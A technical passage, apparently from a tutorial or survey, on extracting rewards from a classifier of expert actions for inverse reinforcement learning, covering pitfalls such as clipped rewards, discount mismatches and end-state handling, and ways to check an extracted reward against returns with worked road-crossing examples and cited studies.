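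Other inverse methods have had mixed results. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted an adversarial method to images. Its agent played the simple game Catcher well and scored some points in the racing game Enduro, but did not match the Enduro expert. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained a deep Q-network on a learned reward in nine games and beat imitation in seven. But people had also told the system which of the agent's trajectories they preferred, so the reward contained information that the demonstrations lacked. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) similarly uses rankings of the demonstrations to learn a reward that can produce better play than the demonstrator's. A classifier's scores contain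 no such information about how to improve on the expert.

Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues used a deep Q-network inside Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*. Their agent learned from 90 demonstrations on a simulated three-lane highway, and after six rounds it avoided every wall and obstacle in the tests. They argue that a reward generalizes better to new situations than a copied policy does, but they did not train a classifier on the same demonstrations for comparison.

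### Clipped rewards, discounts and skipped frames

Training can also produce a worse policy than the classifier's. The extracted reward subtracts γ m(s'), and the training target adds γ max Q(s',a'). These terms cancel only if extraction and training treat the next state the same way, but several common settings in deep Q-learning prevent this.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that they could use one learning rate for all their games. They noted that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. With the original scores for the road crossing, clipping lowers the return for crossing from 2 to −0.1, but waiting forever returns −10, so the pedestrian still crosses. If 10 is added to both scores at A, the rewards there become 9.3 and 0.2, and clipping turns both into 1. Crossing then returns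 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and waiting forever returns 10, so the pedestrian stays at the kerb.

Dividing every reward by the same positive number is a safer way to control the size of the rewards, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Tucker and colleagues normalised their rewards to stabilise training. Normalisation often also subtracts the average reward, which is risky in a task that can end, because the total subtracted then depends on how long the episode lasts. In the road example, adding any constant above about 1.24 to all four rewards makes waiting forever the best policy.

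The training targets also show why a larger discount kept the pedestrian at the kerb in the earlier road example. If extraction uses γ and training uses a larger discount γ', each target includes a bonus of (γ' − γ) m(s') even when the new network equals q. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 and a top score of 20 in the next state, the bonus is 1.8, more than either score gap in that example. This bonus gives the agent a reason to stay in states with high scores.

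Skipping frames can unintentionally change the discount. To save computation, Mnih and colleagues let the agent choose an action only on every k-th frame and repeated it in between. Suppose an engineer fits a reward to transitions one frame apart, with γ = 0.99, in a long stretch of play where the top score stays at 20. The best action earns 20 − 0.99 × 20 = 0.2 per frame. If the agent then chooses every four frames, receives this reward once per choice and discounts by 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, an endless stretch is worth about 5 instead of 20. A single reward for finishing would not shrink in the same way, so the agent may prefer to finish when the expert would have continued.

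The fix is to extract the reward over the same interval, subtracting γ⁴ times the top score four frames later. The reward per choice is then 0.79, and the stretch is worth 20 again. This assumes q(s,a) is the value of holding a button for four frames, even if the classifier learned from one-frame presses.

### Poor coverage

During exploration, the agent reaches states and actions that are missing from the demonstrations, and a learned reward still assigns them a number. In the driving experiment, some sensors never gave certain distance readings. For example, a side sensor never measures a distance greater than the width of the road. These missing readings were given a weight of 0.

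Whether 0 is a harmless default depends on the other rewards. Suppose an engineer uses the logarithm of the pedestrian's action probabilities as the reward, which is −0.31 for going at A and −0.20 at B. If a short recording contains no waits and the regressor gives them 0, crossing returns −0.49 and waiting returns 0. The pedestrian never leaves the kerb because the unknown action has a higher reward than the known ones. If the rewards were mostly positive, the same default would discourage the agent from trying unknown actions.

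Labelling each new transition with r̂ avoids the regressor's defaults, but the classifier's scores in unfamiliar states are still extrapolations. The agent can also fill its replay buffer with transitions from such states, and it then learns mostly from extrapolated scores.

### End states

A neural classifier outputs scores for any frame, including the last frame of a game, where nobody chooses an action. Deep Q-learning gives this frame a value of 0. If the extraction program subtracts the classifier's score for this frame instead of 0, the subtraction no longer cancels with the value that Q-learning adds.

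Suppose training has added 20 to every score in the road example, including those for the end frame, whose top score was 0 before. No predicted action changes. The program can extract a reward using either the end frame's score of 20 or a value of 0:

| State and action | Score | Reward, end frame scored 20 | Reward, end frame set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 22 | 22 − 20.7 = 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A, wait | 21 | 21 − 19.8 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
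| B, go | 23 | 23 − 18 = 5 | 23 |
| B, wait | 21.5 | 21.5 − 20.7 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

Extraction gives the end frame a score of 20, but training gives it a value of 0, so crossing returns only 1.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.8. Waiting at the kerb forever returns 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12, so the trained pedestrian never crosses, although the classifier predicts "go" in both places. If extraction also sets the end frame to 0, crossing returns 1.3 + 0.9 × 23 = 22 and waiting still returns 12, so the pedestrian crosses. Training with an end value of 20 would also restore the right policy.

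Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula. If a trajectory ends after N steps, shaping with potential Φ changes its return by

γᴺ Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The starting term is the same for every policy, but the ending term depends on when and where the policy finishes. An offset of 20 is a potential of −20, so the return from crossing in two steps rises from 2 to 2 − 0.81 × 20 + 20 = 5.8. Waiting forever has no ending term, so its return rises by the full 20, from −8 to 12, and waiting becomes better than crossing. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the potential is 0 wherever a trajectory ends.

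A negative offset can make the agent finish too early. Suppose the pedestrian could also go home from A, which ends the episode and has a score of 0. If we subtract 30 from every score and make the same mistake with the end frame, crossing returns −3.7 and going home returns −3, so the pedestrian goes home.

Different end frames can also have different scores. In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward gets the higher shaped reward at any discount above about 0.1. An earlier proposal was to leave only the last step unshaped, but Grześ points out that the same imbalance can then arise one step earlier.

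The adversarial methods mentioned earlier, which reward the agent for steps that a second classifier classifies as the expert's, have the same problem with endings. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that one common form of this reward is always positive, so an agent can gain by delaying the end, while another is always negative, which encourages the agent to finish early. In their example, an expert takes two steps to a goal, and an agent may step back once before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's total discounted reward only if the reward for the first step is below about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. With the trained classifier, the ratio would be about 63 per cent.

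This also makes good results harder to interpret. If the task is to stay upright, any positive reward encourages the right behaviour, whatever the method has learned from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a reward with the right sign can sometimes give good results without any expert trajectories.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* marks end states with a flag and learns a reward for them. It also gives an exact formula for the value of staying in an end state forever, but using the formula was much less stable in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that a game may have several endings, only some of which count as success. If most of the reward comes from reaching an end state, the agent may not learn to distinguish the expert's ending from a failure.

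Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, found a related fault in IQ-Learn, even though IQ-Learn sets the end value to 0 when extracting the reward. They show that one version of its training amounts to pushing the reward towards a fixed high value on the expert's steps and a fixed low value on the agent's. If the low value is −1 and γ = 0.99, crashing at once gives a total discounted reward of −1, while continuing to play badly can give a total as low as −100. Their correction makes the end state repeat its reward forever, so a crash also gives −100.

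Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a target without entering a surrounding area that ended the episode. The expert never entered that area. The agent with the original rule failed to reach the target consistently, while the one with the corrected rule succeeded. The researchers suggest the same cause for IQ-Learn's poor results on simulated walking and hopping robots, whose episodes end when they fall. *RAPID* (2025) uses their method, including its treatment of end states, to train a drone to fly by camera.

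Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even though the game could have continued. If the program treats the cut-off as the end of the game and drops the next state's value from the target, the reward must not subtract that state's score either. Otherwise, a pedestrian whose episode stops on reaching B gets a reward of −0.7 for a step with a score of 2. Müller and Kudenko likewise require a potential of 0 at a cut-off. It is usually simpler to record that the game hasn't ended and keep the next state's value in both the target and the reward.

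## Comparing the collected reward with the score function's prediction

Clipped rewards, a changed discount and a wrongly scored end frame all alter the total reward an agent collects. An engineer can check for these faults with the return comparison, which sums the discounted reward along a trajectory and compares the total with the classifier's score for the first state and action. The two often differ even when nothing is wrong, so we need to know exactly how much they should differ.

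### What a trajectory should return

Suppose an agent takes T steps, from s₀ to s_T, and receives the sampled reward r̂ = q(s,a) − γ m(s') on each. The first step contributes q(s₀,a₀) − γ m(s₁), the second contributes γ q(s₁,a₁) − γ² m(s₂), and so on. For every state in between, the sum contains the score of the action taken there and, with the opposite sign and the same discount, the state's top score. Each such pair is minus a score gap, so

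return = q(s₀,a₀) − γᵀ m(s_T) − Σ γᵗ [ m(s_t) − q(s_t,a_t) ],

where t runs from 1 to T − 1. The agent starts with the score of its first action and loses the discounted gap of each later one. It also loses the discounted top score of the state where the counting stops, which is 0 if the episode ends there.

| Actions from A | Discounted rewards | Return | Score of first action | Discounted later gaps |
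|---|---|---|---|---|
| go, go | −0.7 + 2.7 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| go, wait, go | −0.7 − 1.08 + 2.43 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| wait, go, go | −0.8 − 0.63 + 2.43 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the pedestrian wastes a step at the kerb, but the collected reward still matches the prediction because the score of 1 for waiting already accounts for the delay.

The comparison needs the discounted total. The plain total for "go, go" is −0.7 + 3 = 2.3, which matches no score. Without discounting, the top scores along the way cancel only in part, and each leaves a remainder of (1 − γ) m(s_t). In a game of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 and top scores of 20, these remainders add up to about 200, so perfect play has a plain total of about 220 against a score of 20. Training logs often show plain totals, so it is easy to use the wrong total by mistake.

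### The same sum for a softmax expert

If the reward comes from the soft inverse Bellman equation, V replaces m, and the gap becomes V(s) − q(s,a), which equals −log π(a|s). Counting the first action in the same way as the others gives

return = V(s₀) − γᵀ V(s_T) + Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t),

with t running from 0 to T − 1. Every action now costs something unless the expert was certain to take it. Crossing without delay returns 1.82 against a score of 2, and the missing 0.18 is the discounted cost of going at B, which the expert does only 82 per cent of the time.

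A pedestrian who chooses at random with the softmax probabilities collects 1.05 on average from A, less than half the soft value of 2.31. The other 1.26 is the discounted entropy of the choices, which the soft value includes but the extracted reward doesn't. For an agent trained with an entropy term, reward plus entropy is therefore the right quantity to compare with V(s₀). The difference can be very large in a long game. If an expert chooses evenly among four actions, entropy adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the gap at each step, or about 139 in total at γ = 0.99.

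### Why any score function agrees with its own reward

Neither derivation depends on how q was obtained. Suppose a network with random weights scores going and waiting at 0.3 and 0.5 in A, and at −0.2 and 0.1 in B. Its greedy policy waits at the kerb forever. The extracted reward for waiting there is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, and collecting it forever returns 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, exactly the score. The score and the collected reward therefore match as well for a pedestrian who never crosses as for one who copies the expert. Likewise, the Freeway network of Bogdanovic and colleagues would have agreed with its extracted reward as closely before its 24 hours of training as after.

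Piot and colleagues point out that every score function is optimal for some reward, which extraction finds. State offsets don't affect the agreement between the score and the return either, because they change both by the same amount.

Comparing the returns is still useful because it tests whether the program computes the reward correctly, the regressor fits it well, and reinforcement learning finds a good policy. Showing that the reward is the expert's own requires other evidence, such as results on a task where the true reward is known.

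Checking the temporal-difference error is easier and looks similar, but it is an even weaker test. This error is the training target minus the current estimate, and many programs report it routinely. For q under its own sampled reward, the error is zero on every transition because the target equals the score. With a fitted reward, it equals R̂(s,a) − r̂, so it measures only how far the regressor missed that sample.

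A non-zero error may also be harmless. In the version of the road crossing with traffic, the targets computed from the average reward for going from A average 2, which is the correct value, but their mean squared distance from 2 is 0.13. Even a perfect network would always have this loss. Piot and colleagues note that, in general, a squared error computed from single transitions is a biased estimate of the squared error one wants.

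### Predicted and realised value on Atari

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given, comparing predictions with returns is a real test of the predictions. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, applied this test to deep Q-networks trained to play Atari games. During training, they regularly averaged the network's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policy, computed the discounted return that followed each visited state, and averaged those returns. If the estimates had been unbiased, their average at the end of training would have matched the average return.

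The estimates were too high in all 49 games. The cause is the maximum in the training target, which tends to select actions whose values the network currently overestimates. If all m actions in a state are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for 18, the number of actions on a full Atari joystick. Training then passes the excess back to earlier states.

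To reduce this bias, van Hasselt and colleagues introduced Double DQN, which chooses the next action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy. The estimates came much closer to the returns, and the median score across games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of human level. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the original network's scores had fallen just as its estimates began to rise sharply. A wrong prediction doesn't always mean a bad policy, however, since the original network played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly.

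Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, repeated the measurement on 57 games. They subtracted the average achieved return from the average predicted value over every state-action pair in the completed evaluation episodes. Because the networks learned from clipped rewards, they clipped the rewards in the returns as well. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward. Their own algorithm trains two Q-functions, each supplying values for the other's targets, and it reduced the overestimation in 42 games. A variant with two fully separate networks often underestimated instead, and it performed worse in aggregate than the variants with shared layers.

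These experiments start with a reward and learn values from it. An apprentice's program computes the reward from the values, so the classifier's scores can't be too high or too low for that reward. However, the new network learns its values from the extracted reward, so it can overestimate them like any other deep Q-network. Its own estimate is therefore worth recording alongside the score and the return.

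### Why a small training error is not enough

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to rely on the new network's training loss in place of the extra play, even though this would save time. The paper studies a simpler task, estimating the value of a fixed policy under a given reward. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and the value error is the estimate's distance from the true value.

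The first reason is that errors in neighbouring states cancel. If every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If each estimate is randomly too high or too low by 1, the expected absolute Bellman error is 1, even though the estimates are just as far from the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

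The second reason is missing data. Suppose the pedestrian's record contains only the step from A to B, with its reward of −0.7. A network that assigns a value of 10 to B and −0.7 + 9 = 8.3 to the step from A satisfies the Bellman equation on the whole record. The correct values are 3 for B and 2 for the step, but infinitely many other pairs also satisfy the equation.

In their experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated expert policies on five simulated robots, using data from noisier versions of the same policies. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, moved its estimates towards targets that it held fixed for a while, much as deep Q-learning does. With the noisiest data, the results were:

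| Robot | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. The fitted method had a Bellman error over a hundred times larger on every robot, but its value error was about half as large or less. For a single method with data from the policy being evaluated, the two errors rose and fell together. But the Bellman error can't show that an apprentice's new network has learned the right values, and running the policy gives much more direct evidence.

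### Where differences come from

For any logged trajectory, an engineer can split the difference between score and return into three parts. Let R_t be the reward that the agent actually received at step t, and let r̂_t be the sampled reward recomputed from the classifier, with end states set to 0. Then

q(s₀,a₀) − return = Σ γᵗ [ m(s_t) − q(s_t,a_t) ] + γᵀ m(s_T) + Σ γᵗ ( r̂_t − R_t ),

where the first sum starts at t = 1 and the last at t = 0. The first part is the cost of later actions that the classifier didn't rank highest. The second comes from stopping early, and the third from any difference between the exact reward and the one in use. All three need only the classifier and the log.

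**Random transitions** affect only the third part, and only if the program uses the average reward instead of the sampled reward r̂. With the average reward, in the version with traffic, a pedestrian who crosses at once collects −0.52 + 2.7 = 2.18, and one who has to wait once for traffic collects 1.44. The returns average 2 over many attempts, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. With r̂, every attempt returns exactly 2, however long the pedestrian waits, so any discrepancy is a programming error.

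**Regression error** can add up over a long trajectory. If the fitted reward is off by at most ε at each step, the return is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). How close the return error gets to this limit depends on the signs of the reward errors. At γ = 0.99, a regressor that is 0.05 too low on every step lowers the return of a very long episode by 5. If the same error alternates in sign, the return changes by only about 0.025. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that the value error equals the average signed Bellman error over the states and actions that follow, divided by 1 − γ. Returns can therefore differ greatly even when the average absolute error on held-out transitions is small.

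**Stopping early** removes γᵀ m(s_T) from the collected reward. At γ = 0.99 and a top score of 20, the missing amount is 7.3 for an episode cut off after 100 steps and 0.13 for one cut off after 500. Adding the term back corrects this. Nagarajan and colleagues do the equivalent by adding the network's own value for the state where a time limit stopped the game. Their limit was 27,000 steps, so the added value had a weight below 0.005 for over 98 per cent of the states and actions in such an episode.

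**Exploration** causes gaps unrelated to what the agent has learned. If an agent acts at random 5 per cent of the time and each random action has a gap of 1.5, the return falls by 7.4 over a long game at γ = 0.99. At 0.1 per cent, the rate that Nagarajan and colleagues used for evaluation, it falls by 0.15. They kept the rate above zero because a Breakout player who has lost a life must press a particular button to launch the next ball, and an agent that always prefers another button would wait until time runs out.

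Klein's expert-only rule lowers the return of trajectories that begin with waiting to 0.1 at A, where the score is 1, and to 1 at B, where the score is 1.5. A comparison that includes only trajectories beginning with the top-scoring action will miss this fault.

### How to run the comparison

Before training anything, an engineer can run the classifier's greedy policy and add up r̂. After the end term is added back, the return must equal the score up to rounding error, because there are no gaps. This check takes a few minutes and reveals wrong signs, misaligned frames and mismatched discounts. Adding up the fitted reward along the same trajectories then tests the regressor on the states that the classifier's policy visits.

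The full comparison uses the newly trained policy:

1. Choose many start states whose scores differ widely. Include some from outside the expert's recordings, and begin some runs with an action that the classifier doesn't rank highest.
2. Before each run, record the score q(s₀,a₀), the top score m(s₀) and the new network's own estimate Q(s₀,a₀).
3. Take the chosen first action, then follow the trained policy with little or no exploration. Add up the reward used in training, with the same discount, and add back γᵀ m(s_T) if the run was cut short.
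4. Average repeated runs from the same start if transitions are random. Record the three parts of the difference for each run.
5. Across all starts, fit a straight line that predicts the return from the score, and compute the rank correlation, which measures only whether higher scores go with higher returns.

The new network should start from fresh weights. If it starts from the classifier's weights and the reward is r̂, it already has the right values, and the comparison doesn't test training. The fitted line should predict the return from the score. Because the score is exact and the return is noisy, that line should have a slope of 1 if everything worked, whereas predicting the score from the return would give a lower slope even then.

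An average over all starts, as in the Atari studies, can hide errors that cancel, such as predicted returns that are too high in one part of a game and too low in another. It also can't show whether the scores distinguish good starts from bad ones. Using states from the same episode adds many more points for the line, but these states resemble one another, so any error bars should be calculated with whole episodes as the unit.

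The four possible starts in the road crossing are too few for real statistics but enough to show how the numbers behave. Each row below assumes that the agent has found the best policy for its reward:

| Reward in use | A, go | A, wait | B, go | B, wait | Slope | Intercept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every reward halved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
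| Clipped to 1 or −1 | −0.1 | −1.09 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.96 | −1.88 | 0.95 |
| Expert-only rule | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1.45 | −1.19 | 1 |

Halving every reward is harmless and can be identified from the slope. Clipping leaves the slope close to 1 but causes a large loss, which shows up in the intercept. The expert-only rule preserves the order of the four starts, so its rank correlation is perfect. Without the two starts that begin with waiting, its slope and intercept would also be perfect.

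### How to read the result

A slope below 1 often means that runs stopped too early. If the top score stays roughly constant during play and the end term isn't added back, the slope is about 1 − γᵀ, or 0.63 after 100 steps at γ = 0.99. A regressor that predicts values too close to the average reward can also lower the slope. An intercept away from 0 with a slope near 1 suggests an error of similar size in every run, such as a constant bias in the reward over long episodes of similar length.

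A rank correlation that is low is harder to interpret. If all the start states have top scores between 19 and 21 and the returns vary by 5 from run to run, the correlation will be low even if the reward and the policy are both correct. More varied start states or more repeated runs would show whether this is the cause.

The new network's own estimate and the size of the gaps help to locate a fault:

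| Return | New network's estimate | Gaps in the log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the score | Equal to the score | Small | Extraction, regression and training worked |
| Equal to the score | Higher | Small | The network overestimates, but its policy is good |
| Below the score | Close to the return | Large | Training settled on a worse policy and valued it correctly |
| Below the score | Close to the score | Large | The policy goes wrong in later states, or exploration was left on |
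| Below the score | Close to the return | Small | The reward in use is lower than the exact one |
| Above the top score | Any | Any | The reward in use is higher than the exact one |

The third row is common when an agent hasn't explored enough. A pedestrian who has never reached the far side may learn that stepping into the road only leads to negative rewards, which will affect both the behaviour and the estimate. More exploration then helps more than a better regressor. In the fifth row, training has worked and the engineer should check the reward. One possible cause is a mishandled end frame. When the end frame had a score of 20 in the earlier example, crossing returned 5.8 instead of 22, a difference of exactly 0.81 × 20.

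Large gaps are also suspicious when the return is close to the score. They mean that the agent often chose an action other than the classifier's top choice, and the reward in use offset the gaps. Ties can't explain the large gaps, because an action that ties for the top has a gap of 0.

### Returns above the top score

Under the exact reward, q is the optimal Q-function, so no policy can average more than m(s₀) from s₀. If the first action is fixed, the limit is that action's score. An average return clearly above the limit therefore proves there is a fault, but a low return may only mean that the agent plays badly.

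A single wrong prediction can push the return above the limit. Suppose a regressor predicts a reward of 0.25 for waiting at the kerb instead of −0.8 and gets the other three rewards right. The best policy is then to wait forever, for a return of 2.5, although the top score at A is 2. Under the classifier's policy, the pedestrian crosses without waiting and still collects exactly 2 from the fitted reward. The error appears only when an agent trains on this reward and finds it. Reinforcement learning favours actions whose predicted rewards are too high, so a regressor that is unbiased on its own training data can still be biased upwards on the trained policy's trajectories.

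The return also shows whether the new network or the regressor is overestimating. If the network overrates its actions, as in the experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, its estimate rises but the agent doesn't collect any more reward. If the regressor overrates an action, the agent collects the excess as reward, and the return goes above the limit.

The expert-only rule can produce far larger violations. In the earlier example where the rule made standing in the road forever the best policy, the return from A is 9.3 + 0.9 × 20 = 27.3, more than double the top score of 12.

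A high return should be called a fault only if it is an average, since lucky traffic can give a correct program a return of 2.18. Returns from runs that stopped early must also include their end term, especially when scores are negative. For example, if an offset of −10 lowers every score at A and B, stepping off the kerb earns −8 + 0.9 × 7 = −1.7, far above the top score of −8. Adding the missing end term, 0.9 × (−7), brings the total back to −8.

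For soft rewards, the same limit applies to reward plus entropy, with V(s₀) in place of m(s₀). The reward alone cannot exceed this limit either, because the entropy of a choice among discrete actions is never negative.

### An untrained network as a control

Any score function agrees with the reward extracted from it, so a good result for a trained classifier means little without an untrained one for comparison. The control repeats the extraction, regression, reinforcement learning and comparison with a network of the same design but random weights. Untrained networks tend to give nearly the same score to every state, which leaves little variation for a slope or a rank correlation to measure. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, so that they vary as much as the trained ones, solves this without changing the network's preferred actions. A classifier trained on randomly shuffled action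 labels is a useful second control because it has been through the same optimisation.

If both networks agree with their rewards, the programs work, but the agreement is no evidence that the trained network has learned the expert's goals. We should expect this result from exact or nearly exact calculations. The trained network may well play much better, but its accuracy in predicting the expert's actions already explains that.

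If both fail in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as the discount or how end frames are treated. If only the trained network fails, its scores may be the problem. A classifier trained for a long time on a consistent expert can have very large score gaps in some states and small ones in others, which makes the resulting rewards hard to fit with a single regressor.

Agreement for the trained network but not the random one shows that the trained network's reward was easier to fit or to optimise. This result is the easiest to over-interpret, because it doesn't show that the trained network's scores favour good moves. Random scores may change abruptly from one frame to the next, which makes their rewards change abruptly too, whereas training tends to make the scores depend on a few features, such as the positions of nearby cars. But a classifier trained to predict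 the worst possible move in every frame would depend on the same features. Its reward might be just as easy to learn, and its pedestrian would walk into the path of cars while collecting exactly the predicted return.

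## Other tests of an extracted reward

The return comparison uses neither the expert's recordings nor the expert's true reward, so the pedestrian who walks into the path of cars still collects the predicted return. Some other tests use the recordings to check whether the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible under the extracted reward. Others use the true reward to check whether a policy trained on the extracted reward does well.

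### Two criteria that can disagree

Suppose a classifier has learned the pedestrian's choices backwards. It scores going and waiting at 1 and 2 in A, and at 1.5 and 3 in B. The extracted rewards for going and waiting are then −1.7 and 0.2 in A, and 1.5 and 0.3 in B. The best policy under this reward is to wait at the kerb forever, which returns 2, the same as the classifier's score for waiting in A. The real pedestrian crosses, which returns −1.7 + 0.9 × 1.5 = −0.35. The expert's shortfall, the best possible return minus the expert's own, is 2 − (−0.35) = 2.35.

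When the extracted reward is exact, this shortfall equals the discounted sum of the score gaps of all the expert's actions, including the first. Here the gaps are 1 and 1.5, so the shortfall is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. The test therefore adds little to checking the classifier's accuracy on new recordings. It is more useful for a fitted reward, whose best policy may differ from the classifier's. Klein's error bound for CSI also limits this shortfall.

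A small shortfall does not show that a reward is useful for training. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so the expert's shortfall is 0, but training on this reward does not favour crossing over waiting forever and may produce either. If the true reward is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for everything else, crossing has a return of 0.9 and waiting forever has a return of 0. Any other constant reward has the same effect in a task that never ends, but if the task can end, the constant's sign alone determines whether the agent prefers to finish, as with the adversarial rewards described earlier.

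The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. A pedestrian who waits once at the kerb before crossing gets a true return of 0.81 instead of 0.9. If a method recovered the true reward, this expert would have a shortfall of 0.09, while the trained policy would do better than the expert.

An engineer can estimate the shortfall without knowing the true reward by adding up the extracted reward along the expert's recordings and comparing the total with the best return achieved in training. If the expert's total is higher than the trained policy's, training has failed. Measuring the policy's true return requires the true reward or a substitute, such as a game score or human ratings of the play.

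### Reward compatibility

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, build a theory of inverse reinforcement learning on the expert's shortfall, which is how far the expert's return falls below the best possible return under a given reward. They call this shortfall the reward's "(non)compatibility" with the demonstrations. In their example, an expert who can choose between a muffin, a cake and a soup eats the muffin. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. The cake is the best choice under both, and the expert's shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second.

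Earlier theory mostly dealt with the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert exactly optimal and excludes both of these. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning this set can require observing the expert in every state, even when the rewards have a very simple form. Their proof uses a one-step task with two actions. One action has the same reward θ in every state, and the other has a reward of 0. If the expert always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the other action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. A single unobserved state has much less effect on the shortfall. With 1,000 equally likely states and θ = 1, the shortfall is 0 if the expert always takes the first action and 0.001 if it takes the other action in one state.

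The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without any reward, until it has enough data to estimate the best return under any reward it is later given. It then takes a candidate reward, averages its total over the expert's recorded trajectories, and subtracts this average from the estimated best return to get the expert's shortfall. It accepts the reward if the shortfall is below a threshold. If the estimated shortfall is accurate to within ε, a threshold of Δ − ε accepts only rewards with a true shortfall of at most Δ, while a threshold of Δ + ε accepts all such rewards and possibly some with a slightly larger shortfall. In a task small enough for a table, the exploration needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the rewards and transitions are linear in known features, it depends on the number of features instead.

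The theory also covers imperfect experts. If we know that the expert's true shortfall lies between L and U, a reward's score is the distance from that range to the expert's shortfall under that reward. When L is above 0, the zero reward no longer gets a perfect score, because every expert's shortfall under it is 0.

Recorded data alone may not determine the shortfall. Suppose an expert acts for two steps and always starts with the same action, which leads to a state with no reward, so there is no record of where the other action leads. If it leads to the same state, the shortfall is 0, but if it leads to a state with a reward of 1, the shortfall is 1. More data from the same behaviour can't settle this. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the smallest and largest shortfalls consistent with the data. Requiring the largest to be 0 is very strict. If all the data come from a consistent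 expert, the only rewards that pass are those for which the expert's action has the highest immediate reward in every visited state. This excludes any reward under which the expert gives something up now for a later gain.

The shortfall also depends on the reward's scale, since halving every reward halves it. Lazzati and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1, but a reward with tiny values can still have a small shortfall. Dividing the shortfall by the difference between the best and worst possible returns would help. For the backwards classifier, the expert's return from A, −0.35, is also the worst possible, so the ratio is 1. For the zero reward, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the problem is at least easy to notice. Estimating the worst return requires another round of training, on the negated reward.

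Even a small ratio doesn't show whether the reward ranks the alternatives to the expert's behaviour correctly. If the muffin's reward is 0.99, the shortfall is the same whether the cake or the soup has the reward of 1. But an agent trained on the reward would always eat whichever has the reward of 1, and if that is the soup, the expert may hate it.

### Measuring the policy's true return

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure that policy's return under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can make a good reward look bad if reinforcement learning fails to optimise it, or a bad reward look good if its faults don't matter in the test environment. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A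 first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the test shows no problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* found a case like this in two small grid worlds. The learned rewards differed clearly from the true ones, but policies trained on either had almost identical true returns. In a modified world containing an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object, giving a true return of 0.

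Video games are convenient for the rollout method because researchers can hide the game score during learning and use it afterwards as the true reward. Tucker and colleagues did this in 2018 with eight trajectories from a simulated expert. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle, gaining 1 point for each falling block it catches and losing 1 for each it misses. Their best agents did about as well as the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points, while the basic version of their method scored 0, the same as random play. Agents trained with improved versions scored some points, having learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

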